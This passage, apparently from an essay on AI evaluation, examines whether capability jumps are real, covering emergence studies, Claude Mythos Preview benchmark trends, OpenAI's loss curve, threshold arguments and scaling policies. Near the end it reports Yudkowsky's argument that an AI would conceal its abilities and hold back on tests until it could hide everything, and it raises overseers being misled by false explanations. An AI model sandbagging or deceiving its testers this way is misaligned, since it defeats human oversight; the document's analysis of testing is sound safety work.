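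Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. For each of several mixtures of news articles and MMLU exam questions, they trained 80 copies of the model, randomly resetting the last layer of each copy first. With 5 per cent exam questions, most of the copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. With 10 per cent, the copies formed two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored at or above the guessing level. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so the metric hadn't created them. But much of what the copies had suddenly learned was only how to answer a multiple-choice question.

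*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of Pythia, a set of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study used ten training runs at each of five model sizes. In one task, the model has to notice that a sequence is repeating and supply the next item. The probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different moments in different runs, and some of the smallest models never made it. Bigger models learned the task earlier on average, and all twenty runs at the two largest sizes succeeded.

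The sudden rise coincided with a change in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied only the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the rise, that version recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence of a real jump in a narrow skill, because probability is a continuous measure and the researchers identified what had changed. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and each main test used a single example. A large model that learns thousands of such skills at different times could still improve smoothly overall.

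A flat score can also hide two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse and then better, while results on easy questions got better, then worse, then better again. At first these trends offset each other, so the total score hardly changed. It rose sharply once results on the easy questions started improving again. The separate curves let Wu and Lo predict where this rise would begin, which they could not have done from the total.

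### When only the whole task counts

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a steep curve isn't proof of a sudden change inside the model. But a gradual change can still have sudden consequences, because some tasks, such as a mathematical proof, fail if a single step is wrong. If breaking into a computer network takes 50 correct actions, an attacker whose reliability on each action rises from 95 to 99 per cent goes from getting in once in 13 attempts to getting in more than half the time. A metric that gives partial credit for incomplete attacks is therefore no use to the defender.

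The tester can use partial credit to make forecasts. If an agent gets 95 per cent of actions right, and that figure has been rising by a percentage point with each version, she can estimate when it will start to finish 50-action tasks. She has to measure precisely, because an agent that gets 98.5 per cent of actions right will finish 47 per cent of its attempts at these tasks, while one that gets 99.5 per cent right will finish 78 per cent. When accuracy is near 99 per cent, she would need to mark about 1,600 actions to get the standard error down to a quarter of a percentage point.

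The tester also assumes that mistakes are independent and never repaired. Suppose an agent that gets 90 per cent of actions right learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes. It now performs like an agent that gets 99 per cent of actions right, and its success rate on whole tasks rises from 0.5 per cent to 61 per cent. She could not have predicted this from its earlier scores for individual actions. Since one modest new skill can cause a jump in completed tasks, she should measure recovery from mistakes separately.

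### Claude Mythos Preview and the old trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Opus 4.6 scores about 153 on Anthropic's version and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months.

Anthropic estimated the change in the pace of progress by fitting one straight line up to a chosen model and a steeper one after it. The estimate depends heavily on which model Anthropic chose.

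| Where the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the bend one model later more than doubles the apparent acceleration, because the new slope then depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Short gaps between releases also make such slopes unreliable. In a list of record scores from Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex 156.2 in early February and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in early March. The rate of increase was 7.5 points a year over the first gap and 30 over the second, a fourfold acceleration. But the range for GPT-5.3 Codex is 153.7 to 159.7, so the whole effect could be noise.

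Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. A line through Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the usual scatter. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, a score the line would have reached about five months later. The most natural explanation is that Mythos Preview was the first of a new and reportedly larger class of model, while the Opus class kept improving at its old pace. Anthropic credited the gain to its human researchers and gave few details.

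The return to trend is reassuring about the speed of progress, but it doesn't help a tester who has to examine Mythos Preview. That model was eight points above the last one she had measured, and the score of a smaller related model nine days later doesn't change that gap.

With later models, the pace did seem to change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably contributed much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a single jump at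 Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted well. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is smaller because part of the rise was a one-time jump.

Progress on Epoch AI's public index had sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster from April 2024 than it had previously, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. This was roughly when developers introduced *reasoning models*, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before they answer. But Epoch AI found no such speed-up on an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on that kind of work. If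 so, progress sped up on the tasks developers had trained models to do, and an index made of those tasks would overstate the change in broader ability.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist split Epoch's trend by company. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and each company's slope roughly doubled once. Because OpenAI held the record during the first period and Anthropic during the next, a chart of record scores can look as if the whole field accelerated twice. The blogger suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reasoning training arriving a year late, rather than from AI speeding up research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a new training method can double the slope once, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep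 raising it.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by this loss, because most of what they build only harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a good text predictor.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a language model's loss. A tester gives the model text it hasn't seen, records the probability it assigned to each correct next *token* (a word or piece of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A probability of 50 per cent contributes 0.69, and one of 90 per cent contributes 0.11. Loss has no pass mark, so it avoids the all-or-nothing problem, but it measures how well the model predicts text rather than whether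 it succeeds at tasks.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the loss of 13 models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fit the curve best if they meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token used to grow by about 2 per cent a year and now grows by about 17 per cent. They left out an unreleased internal model, whose loss continues the fall. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

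Much of the ratio's size comes from how flat the curve was before. If the loss had fallen by 0.044 a year in the early period, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of 3.5 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there is little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a very large drop to GPT-6.2. He also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they were. That could have flattened the early part of the curve, but it can't explain a fall that began two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though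 OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out text is small.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that METR left out the simplest explanation. OpenAI had widely known trouble in scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary progress together, and then used a backlog of computing power to train several bigger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to beat it. It makes a testable prediction, which is that the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

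If models had suddenly become much more intelligent in February, we would expect their scores on tasks to bend as well, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. In a note of 5 December, METR's researchers suggested that ability at tasks depends both on how well the underlying model predicts text and on how well it uses a longer answer to work through a problem. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two. Before 2026, most of the improvement could have come from better use of long answers, which both indexes allow but pretraining loss doesn't measure. If improvement then shifted to the underlying model, the loss would bend sharply while the indexes kept rising at about the same rate. METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

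Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap is bigger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a tester who watched only the loss would have missed all of it. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which produced most of the gain. The finding that ability appears at a certain level of loss was about models that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, so a tester can no longer use it to predict how capable a finished model will be.

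Cotra and colleagues discuss which further data could narrow down the explanations for OpenAI's curve. Raschka wants to see the same curve plotted against the computing power used in training. If the recent models lie on the old line in that plot, OpenAI simply used more computing power, and if they lie below it, its methods improved. Data from other companies also help. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less marked, partly because the loss had never stopped falling. The two companies used different texts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

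### What to do with a surprising score

A tester who sees a score far above the trend can work through these checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Run the old version again beside the new one, with the same items, tools, time limit and marking program. A change in the analysis can be enough to move a score, as when METR corrected one modelling mistake and its recent time horizons fell by up to 20 per cent. A change in effort can matter more. GPT-6 Astra passed 14 points more of the DeepSWE tasks at high reasoning effort than at low.
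2. Set fresh items. A model may have met the published ones in its training data, and then it may be remembering answers rather than working them out.
3. Look at partial success. If the old version made 2.5 mistakes in every 50 actions and the new one makes 0.5, the rise from 8 to 61 per cent is what steady improvement predicts. If the old version never got past the third action, some particular obstacle has gone, and it's worth finding out which.
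4. Change the metric in both directions. Use one that gives partial credit and one that doesn't, and make sure that the smooth one rewards knowing the answer, not just hedging. Change the units too, since a tenfold gain in time horizon can be a small step or a large one, as Nguyen and Fithian found.
5. Divide the items by difficulty and plot each group separately, in case two opposite trends had been hiding each other.
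6. Test intermediate versions, including copies saved during training and smaller models of the same family. A skill that climbs from copy to copy grew quickly but continuously. If it appears between two neighbouring copies, the developer can save copies more often around that point and test those. A second training run, if one exists, will show whether the timing was luck.
7. Fit the old trend without the new model and record how far above it the model is, in points and in months. Then move the bend by one model in each direction. If the acceleration changes from 1.9 to 4.3, report both figures.

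Checks 1 and 2 can show that the jump was never real. The others mostly show what kind of jump it was and whether the tester could have predicted it. If giving partial credit turns the jump into a smooth curve, she should use that curve to forecast the next version. But she should decide what the current version will be allowed to do based on the whole tasks it can now finish.

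## Whether intelligence has thresholds or barriers

Some jumps disappear when the tester changes the metric or looks at more versions. Others may be real, because ability could grow unevenly. At some levels a small change to an agent's design might add a lot of ability, and at others no small change might help.

### Machines that build more complex machines

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that a machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes. Animals, by contrast, have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. He concluded that machines can build only simpler machines until they pass a critical level of complexity, after which they can build more complex ones. According to Hall, von Neumann took up self-reproduction to find machines that could get past this "complexity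 barrier". Despite the name, it is a natural threshold, since a new kind of performance appears once a machine is complex enough.

Von Neumann's design for a machine above the critical level has three main parts.

1. A builder reads a description of any machine and makes that machine.
2. A copier duplicates descriptions.
3. A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the duplicate description into the new machine.

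Given a description of all three parts, the machine makes a complete copy of itself. If someone adds a fourth part to the description, the machine makes something more complicated than itself, and later generations inherit the addition. This doesn't violate the limit on algorithmic complexity, because the description of the fourth part came from outside. A copying error could also add a part to the description, much as mutations do in living things.

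So there is at least one natural threshold for building things. But every bacterium is already above it, and about three billion years passed between the first cells and the first animals, so crossing it evidently doesn't guarantee rapid progress or intelligence. The machine also has no way to check whether its fourth part is useful, so von Neumann's argument covers building a better successor but not recognising one.

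### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) illustrates a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes $k$ more on average, and $k$ is less than 1, the total number of splits that follow from a single one, counting itself, is

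$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

This sum is 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and about 1,667 when $k$ is 0.9994. When $k$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach a $k$ of 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. The pile then ran with $k$ at 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

Suppose each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to $k$ further improvements. The process dies out if $k$ is just below 1 and keeps going if $k$ is just above 1, although the two AIs may be almost identical. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is inexact. Each atom splits in much the same way, but an AI has to invent something new each time, so nobody could calculate a fixed $k$ for it. *Why AI may not foom*, a sceptical essay on LessWrong, adds that an AI that ran out of quick insights could probably fall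 back on a slower search instead of stopping. It also argues that we can't infer an AI's doubling time, which could be minutes or decades, from the reactor's.

### Chimpanzees and people

The best-known argument for a natural threshold in intelligence itself rests on the gap between chimpanzees and people. By Yudkowsky's figures, they share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. Yet people live all over the world, and Hall estimated in 2007 that human births could replace the chimpanzee population in about eight hours. Yudkowsky guesses that one improvement in our ancestors' brains led to another: understanding others helped them understand themselves, which helped with language, which brought politics, which favoured the quick-witted. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he notes that human brains have only about four times the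 volume of chimpanzee brains, but that no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual output. If such a modest change in design mattered so much once, AI developers might find another by accident.

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson measures progress by population and use of resources. On that measure, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each increased the rate of growth by a similar amount. Farming and industry didn't require a new kind of brain, so a leap in power doesn't have to come from one. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he attributes all three changes mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), he has also suggested that early humans got so far ahead because other groups could neither copy what the first humans had nor gain access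 to it by trade.

Hanson expects innovation to consist mostly of many small advances. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a new architecture. He also said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, an estimate that now looks much too long. But progress can be faster than he expected and still consist of small advances.

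Yudkowsky answers that Hanson's growth curves describe a world in which brains stayed roughly the same, so they may not hold once brains improve. He also complains that everyone who forecasts from past cases chooses different ones. Hanson chose farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and an online critic chose failed prophecies of a new world. Hanson distrusts theories that nobody has tested on familiar cases.

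For a tester, the chimpanzee example is more worrying than Hanson's growth rates. Economic growth may have accelerated as much with industry as with the first humans. But a child of hunter-gatherers could grow up to examine a factory engineer, while no chimpanzee could learn to examine a human.

The gap between chimpanzees and people may still be one that can't recur. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls it a zero-to-one difference. Unlike chimpanzees, people have symbolic language and can build up a lot of knowledge over generations. An AI trained on human writing starts with a great deal of that knowledge, and people already have language, so neither can go from zero to one again. Henrich (2008) also traces human success to social learning, pointing out that people differ less genetically than chimpanzees do but behave in far more varied ways. But *We don't understand what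 happened with culture enough* argues that a trait that sets people apart today need not have started the build-up of culture, because some ten thousand generations have since adapted to living with culture.

A simple calculation, using the same arithmetic as Fermi's, shows how culture could produce a threshold without any sudden change in the brain. Suppose each generation of a group keeps 96 per cent of its skills, works out new ones equal to 3 per cent of those it started with, and discovers one more by luck. The multiplier is 0.99, and the group levels off at 100 skills. If its members get slightly better at copying and keep 98 per cent, the multiplier is 1.01, and the number of skills grows without limit. But a commenter in a discussion of this debate pointed out that some skills are easier to copy than others. People might pass on fishing reliably long before they could pass on house-building,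 and then the total would rise more gradually.

### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential reply to the chimpanzee argument. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at those things could have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful, so they should find such changes as they go.

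Someone who studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra may learn it very quickly. A chart would show a jump in their algebra but not in their physics, because they had been working on physics all along. Pope similarly argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's reply into two claims. Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance to the second, that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Researchers have overlooked big ideas before, as when many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. If computers get much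 faster while a good idea is overlooked, finding it later could cause a larger jump. Ngo also suggests that developers might train for whatever is easiest to measure, hoping that other abilities follow, and so miss simple improvements as evolution did.

In his 2021 response to Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability. But he says evolution could not have produced people unless some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain opened up many new subjects at once. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. He sees no reason why an AI with 95 per cent of the necessary ideas should have even a tenth of the effect of one that has them all.

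Apart from a change of pace in 2024, Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily since, which fits Christiano's view better. This doesn't rule out a threshold at a higher level of ability. Christiano's argument also covers only what developers are trying to improve, and he says that other features of a technology can change very quickly. A tester should therefore look for jumps in abilities that nobody is training for, such as finding weaknesses in the test.

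### The jump to universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a gradually improving system can suddenly become *universal*, meaning able to do everything in some domain. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger and larger numbers, but we can write any whole number with the ten digits 0 to 9. Similarly, a fairly simple computer can run any program that a more powerful one can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people made such a jump in their ability to explain things, and can therefore understand anything that any other being could.

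If he is right, even the most capable AI would not differ in kind from people. Hall reached a similar conclusion, that machines would differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively". His main evidence comes from science, where individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions but he sees no upper limit to what the scientific community can learn over time. Hall also thinks the average person may fall just short of universality, though he supports this only with a rough estimate that research scientists need an IQ of about 140.

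People might feel universal because they can't notice the ideas they are unable to have. Hall considers this objection and replies that although nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, people have found ways to represent such objects and predict their properties. This is evidence that people can overcome one apparent limit, but others may remain.

Even if Deutsch is right, the tester may not have enough time. Someone who does one arithmetic operation every ten seconds would need more than 300 years to repeat the billion operations a processor can do in one second. On Deutsch's view the ten-year-old is universal too, yet she can't mark the essay on tax law this afternoon. She should ask the adult to explain, since she might eventually learn enough to mark it, but by then the adult may be working on something else.

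### The balance scale

Studies of child development offer more direct evidence about the ten-year-old. In the *balance-scale task*, which Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder devised, a child looks at a beam that has weights on numbered pegs on each side of its centre and is held still by a pin. The child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or balance once the pin is out. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance from the centre on each side and compare the results, called *torques*.

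In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler reported that children follow one of four rules.

- **Rule I:** the side with more weights falls.
- **Rule II:** the same, but if the weights are equal, the side with weights farther out falls.
- **Rule III:** consider both weight and distance, and guess or muddle through when they conflict.
- **Rule IV:** compare the torques.

Five-year-olds usually follow Rule I. Most older children use Rule II or III, and only a minority of adolescents and adults use Rule IV. Different items distinguish between the rules.

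| Left side | Right side | Which side falls | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weights on peg 2 | 3 weights on peg 2 | left | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 3 weights on peg 4 | 3 weights on peg 2 | left | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 3 weights on peg 2 | 2 weights on peg 4 | right | wrong | wrong | guess | correct |
| 4 weights on peg 2 | 1 weight on peg 3 | left | correct | correct | guess | correct |

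A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at items like the last one, because she now sees a conflict she used to ignore. A tester who used only those items would conclude she was losing ability.

*A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes a study in which Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas looked for sudden changes between Rules I and II in 314 children aged 6 to 10. On six items where only the distances differed, scores clustered at zero and six, with fewer in between. In another test, the difference in distance grew from item to item and then shrank. Some children who began with wrong answers changed partway through.

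- 26 children switched to correct answers and kept giving them.
- 7 switched, then switched back only when the difference was smaller than it had been at the first switch.
- 11 switched both ways at the same difference.

Jansen and van der Maas took the clustering and the first two patterns as signs of a real discontinuity. The third pattern would be natural for a child who notices large differences and misses small ones. But the evidence for sudden switching comes from few children, and nine children switched to correct answers and kept giving them even in a control series where only the shading of the weights changed.

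Schapiro and McClelland explain the same data with a neural network that learns through small changes to its connections. Suppose a child's sensitivity to distance is $s$, the two distances differ by $d$ pegs, and she says "balance" unless $s \times d$ is at least 1. As $s$ grows smoothly, she starts to get four-peg differences right at $s = 0.25$, two-peg differences at $s = 0.5$ and one-peg differences at $s = 1$. A tester who used only two-peg differences would see a sudden change of rule. The actual network also has random variation and learns from its own answers during the test. It accounts for nearly all the data, though a few children changed more than the network did.

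The two accounts make different predictions about a child in transition. If she switches rules, the size of the difference between the torques shouldn't matter much. If her sensitivity grows gradually, she should do better when the difference is large. Researchers found this *torque-difference effect*, but Jansen, van der Maas and others argue that it appears only at extreme differences, while Schapiro and McClelland see a clear trend at every level. In other experiments, children could give graded answers, and they combined weight and distance in a graded way too.

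This makes a gradual change from Rule I to Rule II more likely, but it doesn't show how people reach Rule IV. Someone who multiplies has a method that covers every case, however they learned it. On this task, the gap between a ten-year-old and an adult may be small, because many adults never reach Rule IV and a child who can multiply 47 by 83 could learn it in a few minutes. But the balance scale is one narrow task, and a tax lawyer has learned thousands of things that take longer to teach.

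### When every small change makes things worse

For the simplest kind of barrier, imagine a design with four switches, whose score depends only on how many are on.

| Switches on | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 |

If a program starts with every switch off, changing any one switch lowers the score to 5. A program that changes one switch at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore never reach 10. It could change several switches at once, but the number of designs to test grows quickly. With 40 switches, about 100,000 designs are within four changes of the starting point and about 100 million are within eight.

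Hall explains why a learning agent might get stuck like this. Any agent that learns quickly must assume in advance that some kinds of answer are more likely than others. Those assumptions save time when they are right, but stronger ones make the agent more likely to settle on a local maximum. He gives evolution as a counterexample, since it faced a similar search problem and didn't stop at single cells. He also thinks a community can escape a local maximum that would trap an individual, because its members make different assumptions. He therefore expected unlimited self-improvement to require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which now looks wrong.

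Real designs may have ways around a barrier because they can be changed in many ways. Suppose each possible change has a 99 per cent chance of making a design worse, independently of the others. With 40 changes, there is a 67 per cent chance that all of them make it worse. With 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Real changes aren't independent, so these figures are too optimistic, but they suggest that a barrier in a small example may not exist in a large neural network. A search can also get past a barrier by temporarily accepting worse designs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

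Another way to cross a barrier is to search more widely. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by niplav, simulates an AI that can search farther as it becomes more capable.

1. A program for generating artificial landscapes fills a grid with heights. Each point represents a possible AI design, and its height represents that design's ability.
2. The AI starts at a random point and moves to a neighbouring point if that is higher.
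3. It then searches every point in a box around itself and moves to the highest.
4. The box gets bigger as the AI becomes more capable. Its resources also grow by 0.1 per cent a round, or nearly eightfold over a run, even if it never finds a better design.

Nine of the 14 runs had at least one jump after the first round, and one of the jumps multiplied the AI's ability by about 16. Barriers help to cause jumps in this model, because an AI could stay on a low peak for a long time while its box grew, then jump as soon as the box contained a higher one. But niplav ran each setting only once, and says that real designs would vary far more in ability and wouldn't be laid out on a grid. They later wrote that they no longer endorsed the post very much, so it is better to treat it as an illustration of a mechanism than as evidence that real AI will behave this way.

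### Do gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains?

Chalmers's *proportionality thesis* is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Why AI may not foom* turns this into an equation:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = h\,r\,u$$

Here $u$ is the quality of the AI's software, $h$ is its hardware, and $r$ is how easy it is to find further improvements. If $h$ and $r$ stay constant, $u$ doubles at regular intervals, with no threshold or barrier.

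Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle to the thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the fiftieth is about 107 times as good as the first. If the gains start at 10 per cent but each is only four-fifths of the one before, no generation is more than about 1.63 times as good as the first. Small steps still help, so diminishing returns are not a barrier, but later steps become too small to matter and take a great deal of testing to detect.

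He replied that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might well bring more than 10 per cent in the next generation. His example was Alan Turing, who had a fairly small advantage over an average person in design ability but could design a computer, when the average person could design nothing important. Yudkowsky adds that evolution showed no sign of diminishing returns as it produced human brains. The essay objects that brains may have improved in several ways at once, including size, density and energy supply, and that gains in each could have multiplied gains in the others. Improvements to software alone might do less. If a programmer spends 5 per cent of their time reading code, a tool that makes reading instant saves only that 5 per cent.

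Proportionality would help a tester, because each step would be the same proportion of the ability below it. But the thesis covers only the ability to design, so this would help only if the tester's ability to test grew at the same rate.

### What a jump would break

Extending a trend can't predict a jump, because the data from before the jump contain no sign of it. Fermi, however, knew which layer would make the reactor's chain reaction self-sustaining, because he had a theory and could measure how close the pile was. A tester could similarly count how many further improvements each improvement to an AI leads to. If that number rose slowly from 0.9 to 0.99, she would have some warning. But one new idea might raise it from 0.5 to 1.1, and nobody has a theory of intelligence that would let her predict which idea.

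A weaker tester can measure a jump better with tasks whose answers it can check. Even a child who follows Rule I can remove the pin and see which side falls. An adult who follows Rule IV will get all four items in the table right, and another child who follows Rule I will get two. The child testing them doesn't need to understand torque to see that the adult is better. Planted problems work the same way, as long as some are hard enough for the new version to fail.

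This assumes that the agent is trying to do well. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95 per cent of what it was doing would wait to act until it could conceal everything, because it wouldn't want to get caught. Its test scores might then show no jump. The test might also not cover the new ability. A spoken vocabulary test, for example, won't show that a child has learned to read. So a checkable test can register a jump after it happens, but only in the abilities it covers and only if the agent doesn't hold back.

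A tester who relies on her own judgement fails much sooner. If the child marks the four balance-scale answers by Rule I instead of removing the pin to see which way the scale tips, she will give the other child four out of four and the adult two. A version of an AI that is just below a natural threshold could make the same mistake about its successor and reject it because it had improved.

The best reply is that the adult can explain the answers to the child. A child who learns Rule IV can mark the answers correctly, and if Deutsch is right, she can in principle understand any explanation. But she has to know that the explanation is true. On the balance scale, she can test it by removing the pin. Without such a test, she is relying on the adult's honesty and her own ability to spot a false explanation. The persuasion experiments of November 2026 suggest that people are bad at spotting false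 explanations when they are unsure of the answer.

Jumps in capability are most damaging to plans that need a warning, since a test that registers a jump afterwards is too late for them. Yudkowsky accepts that an almost-as-capable version usually comes first, but he points out that an almost critical nuclear pile existed only an hour before the critical one. An hour's notice would not help a developer who needs two months to prepare safeguards.

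### What a barrier would break

If small steps can't cross a barrier and nobody makes a larger step, the agent stays at a level its tester has already checked. Checking fails only if a larger step takes the agent across the barrier and beyond the hardest problems its tester can set and mark.

An agent that accepts temporary losses may not need to make several changes at once. In the four-switch example, it can turn on one switch at a time, and its score goes from 6 to 5 to 3 to 4. The tester can check each of these versions, because the condition $a_{k+1} \le h_k$ requires only that the new version isn't too capable for the test, not that it's an improvement. The last switch is as small a change to the design as the other three, but it raises the score from 4 to 10, which may be far too large a gain for the tester to check. A developer therefore can't keep steps checkable just by limiting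 how much of the design changes at once.

A barrier can also matter if it holds back the tester, even when no agent jumps past it. In METR's November results, models were much better at well-defined programming than at designing evaluations. If they kept improving at programming in small steps while their ability to design tests stayed the same, their programming would eventually get too far ahead for the tester to measure.

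A long plateau is not very reassuring either. Developers who are stuck have a reason to buy more computing power and try bigger changes, which are the conditions that produced leaps in niplav's model. While scores are flat, the tester has time to write problems well above the current level, which she will need if the next version gets past the barrier.

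## Fixing the points at which to stop and test

Suppose someone filling a bath checks the water every four minutes and turns off the tap if the water would reach the rim within six minutes. If the water is just over six minutes from the rim at one check, it will be just over two minutes away at the next. But if the tap starts running twice as fast right after the first check, the water rises as much in four minutes as it would have in eight, and the bath overflows before the next check.

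A developer that wants to catch dangerous abilities in time needs the same kind of rule. It has to choose a yardstick for progress (the water level), a spacing between tests (four minutes), a safety margin (six minutes) and what to do when a model reaches the policy threshold (turn off the tap). Let $s$ be the largest rise between two tests, $v$ the speed of the rise, $t$ the time it takes to finish testing and act, $e$ the error of the test and $m$ the margin. The rule works if

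$$s + vt + e \le m$$

The developer can choose $m$, but has to guess $s$. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose by about 2.6 points every two months. A developer testing every two months might have doubled that figure to be safe and set a margin of five points. Mythos Preview arrived two months after Opus 4.6 and scored eight points higher.

### Every fourfold rise

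Several AI companies have published rules of this kind, which are the closest thing to stepwise checking in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only a basic technical background make biological weapons.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had all four parts. It measured scale in *effective compute*, which counts the operations used in training and adjusts for better methods. A model trained with twice the operations, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning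 and better tools. The safety margin was a sixfold rise in effective compute, so a model that barely passed one test would, at the next, still need 1.5 times as much to reach the danger level. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

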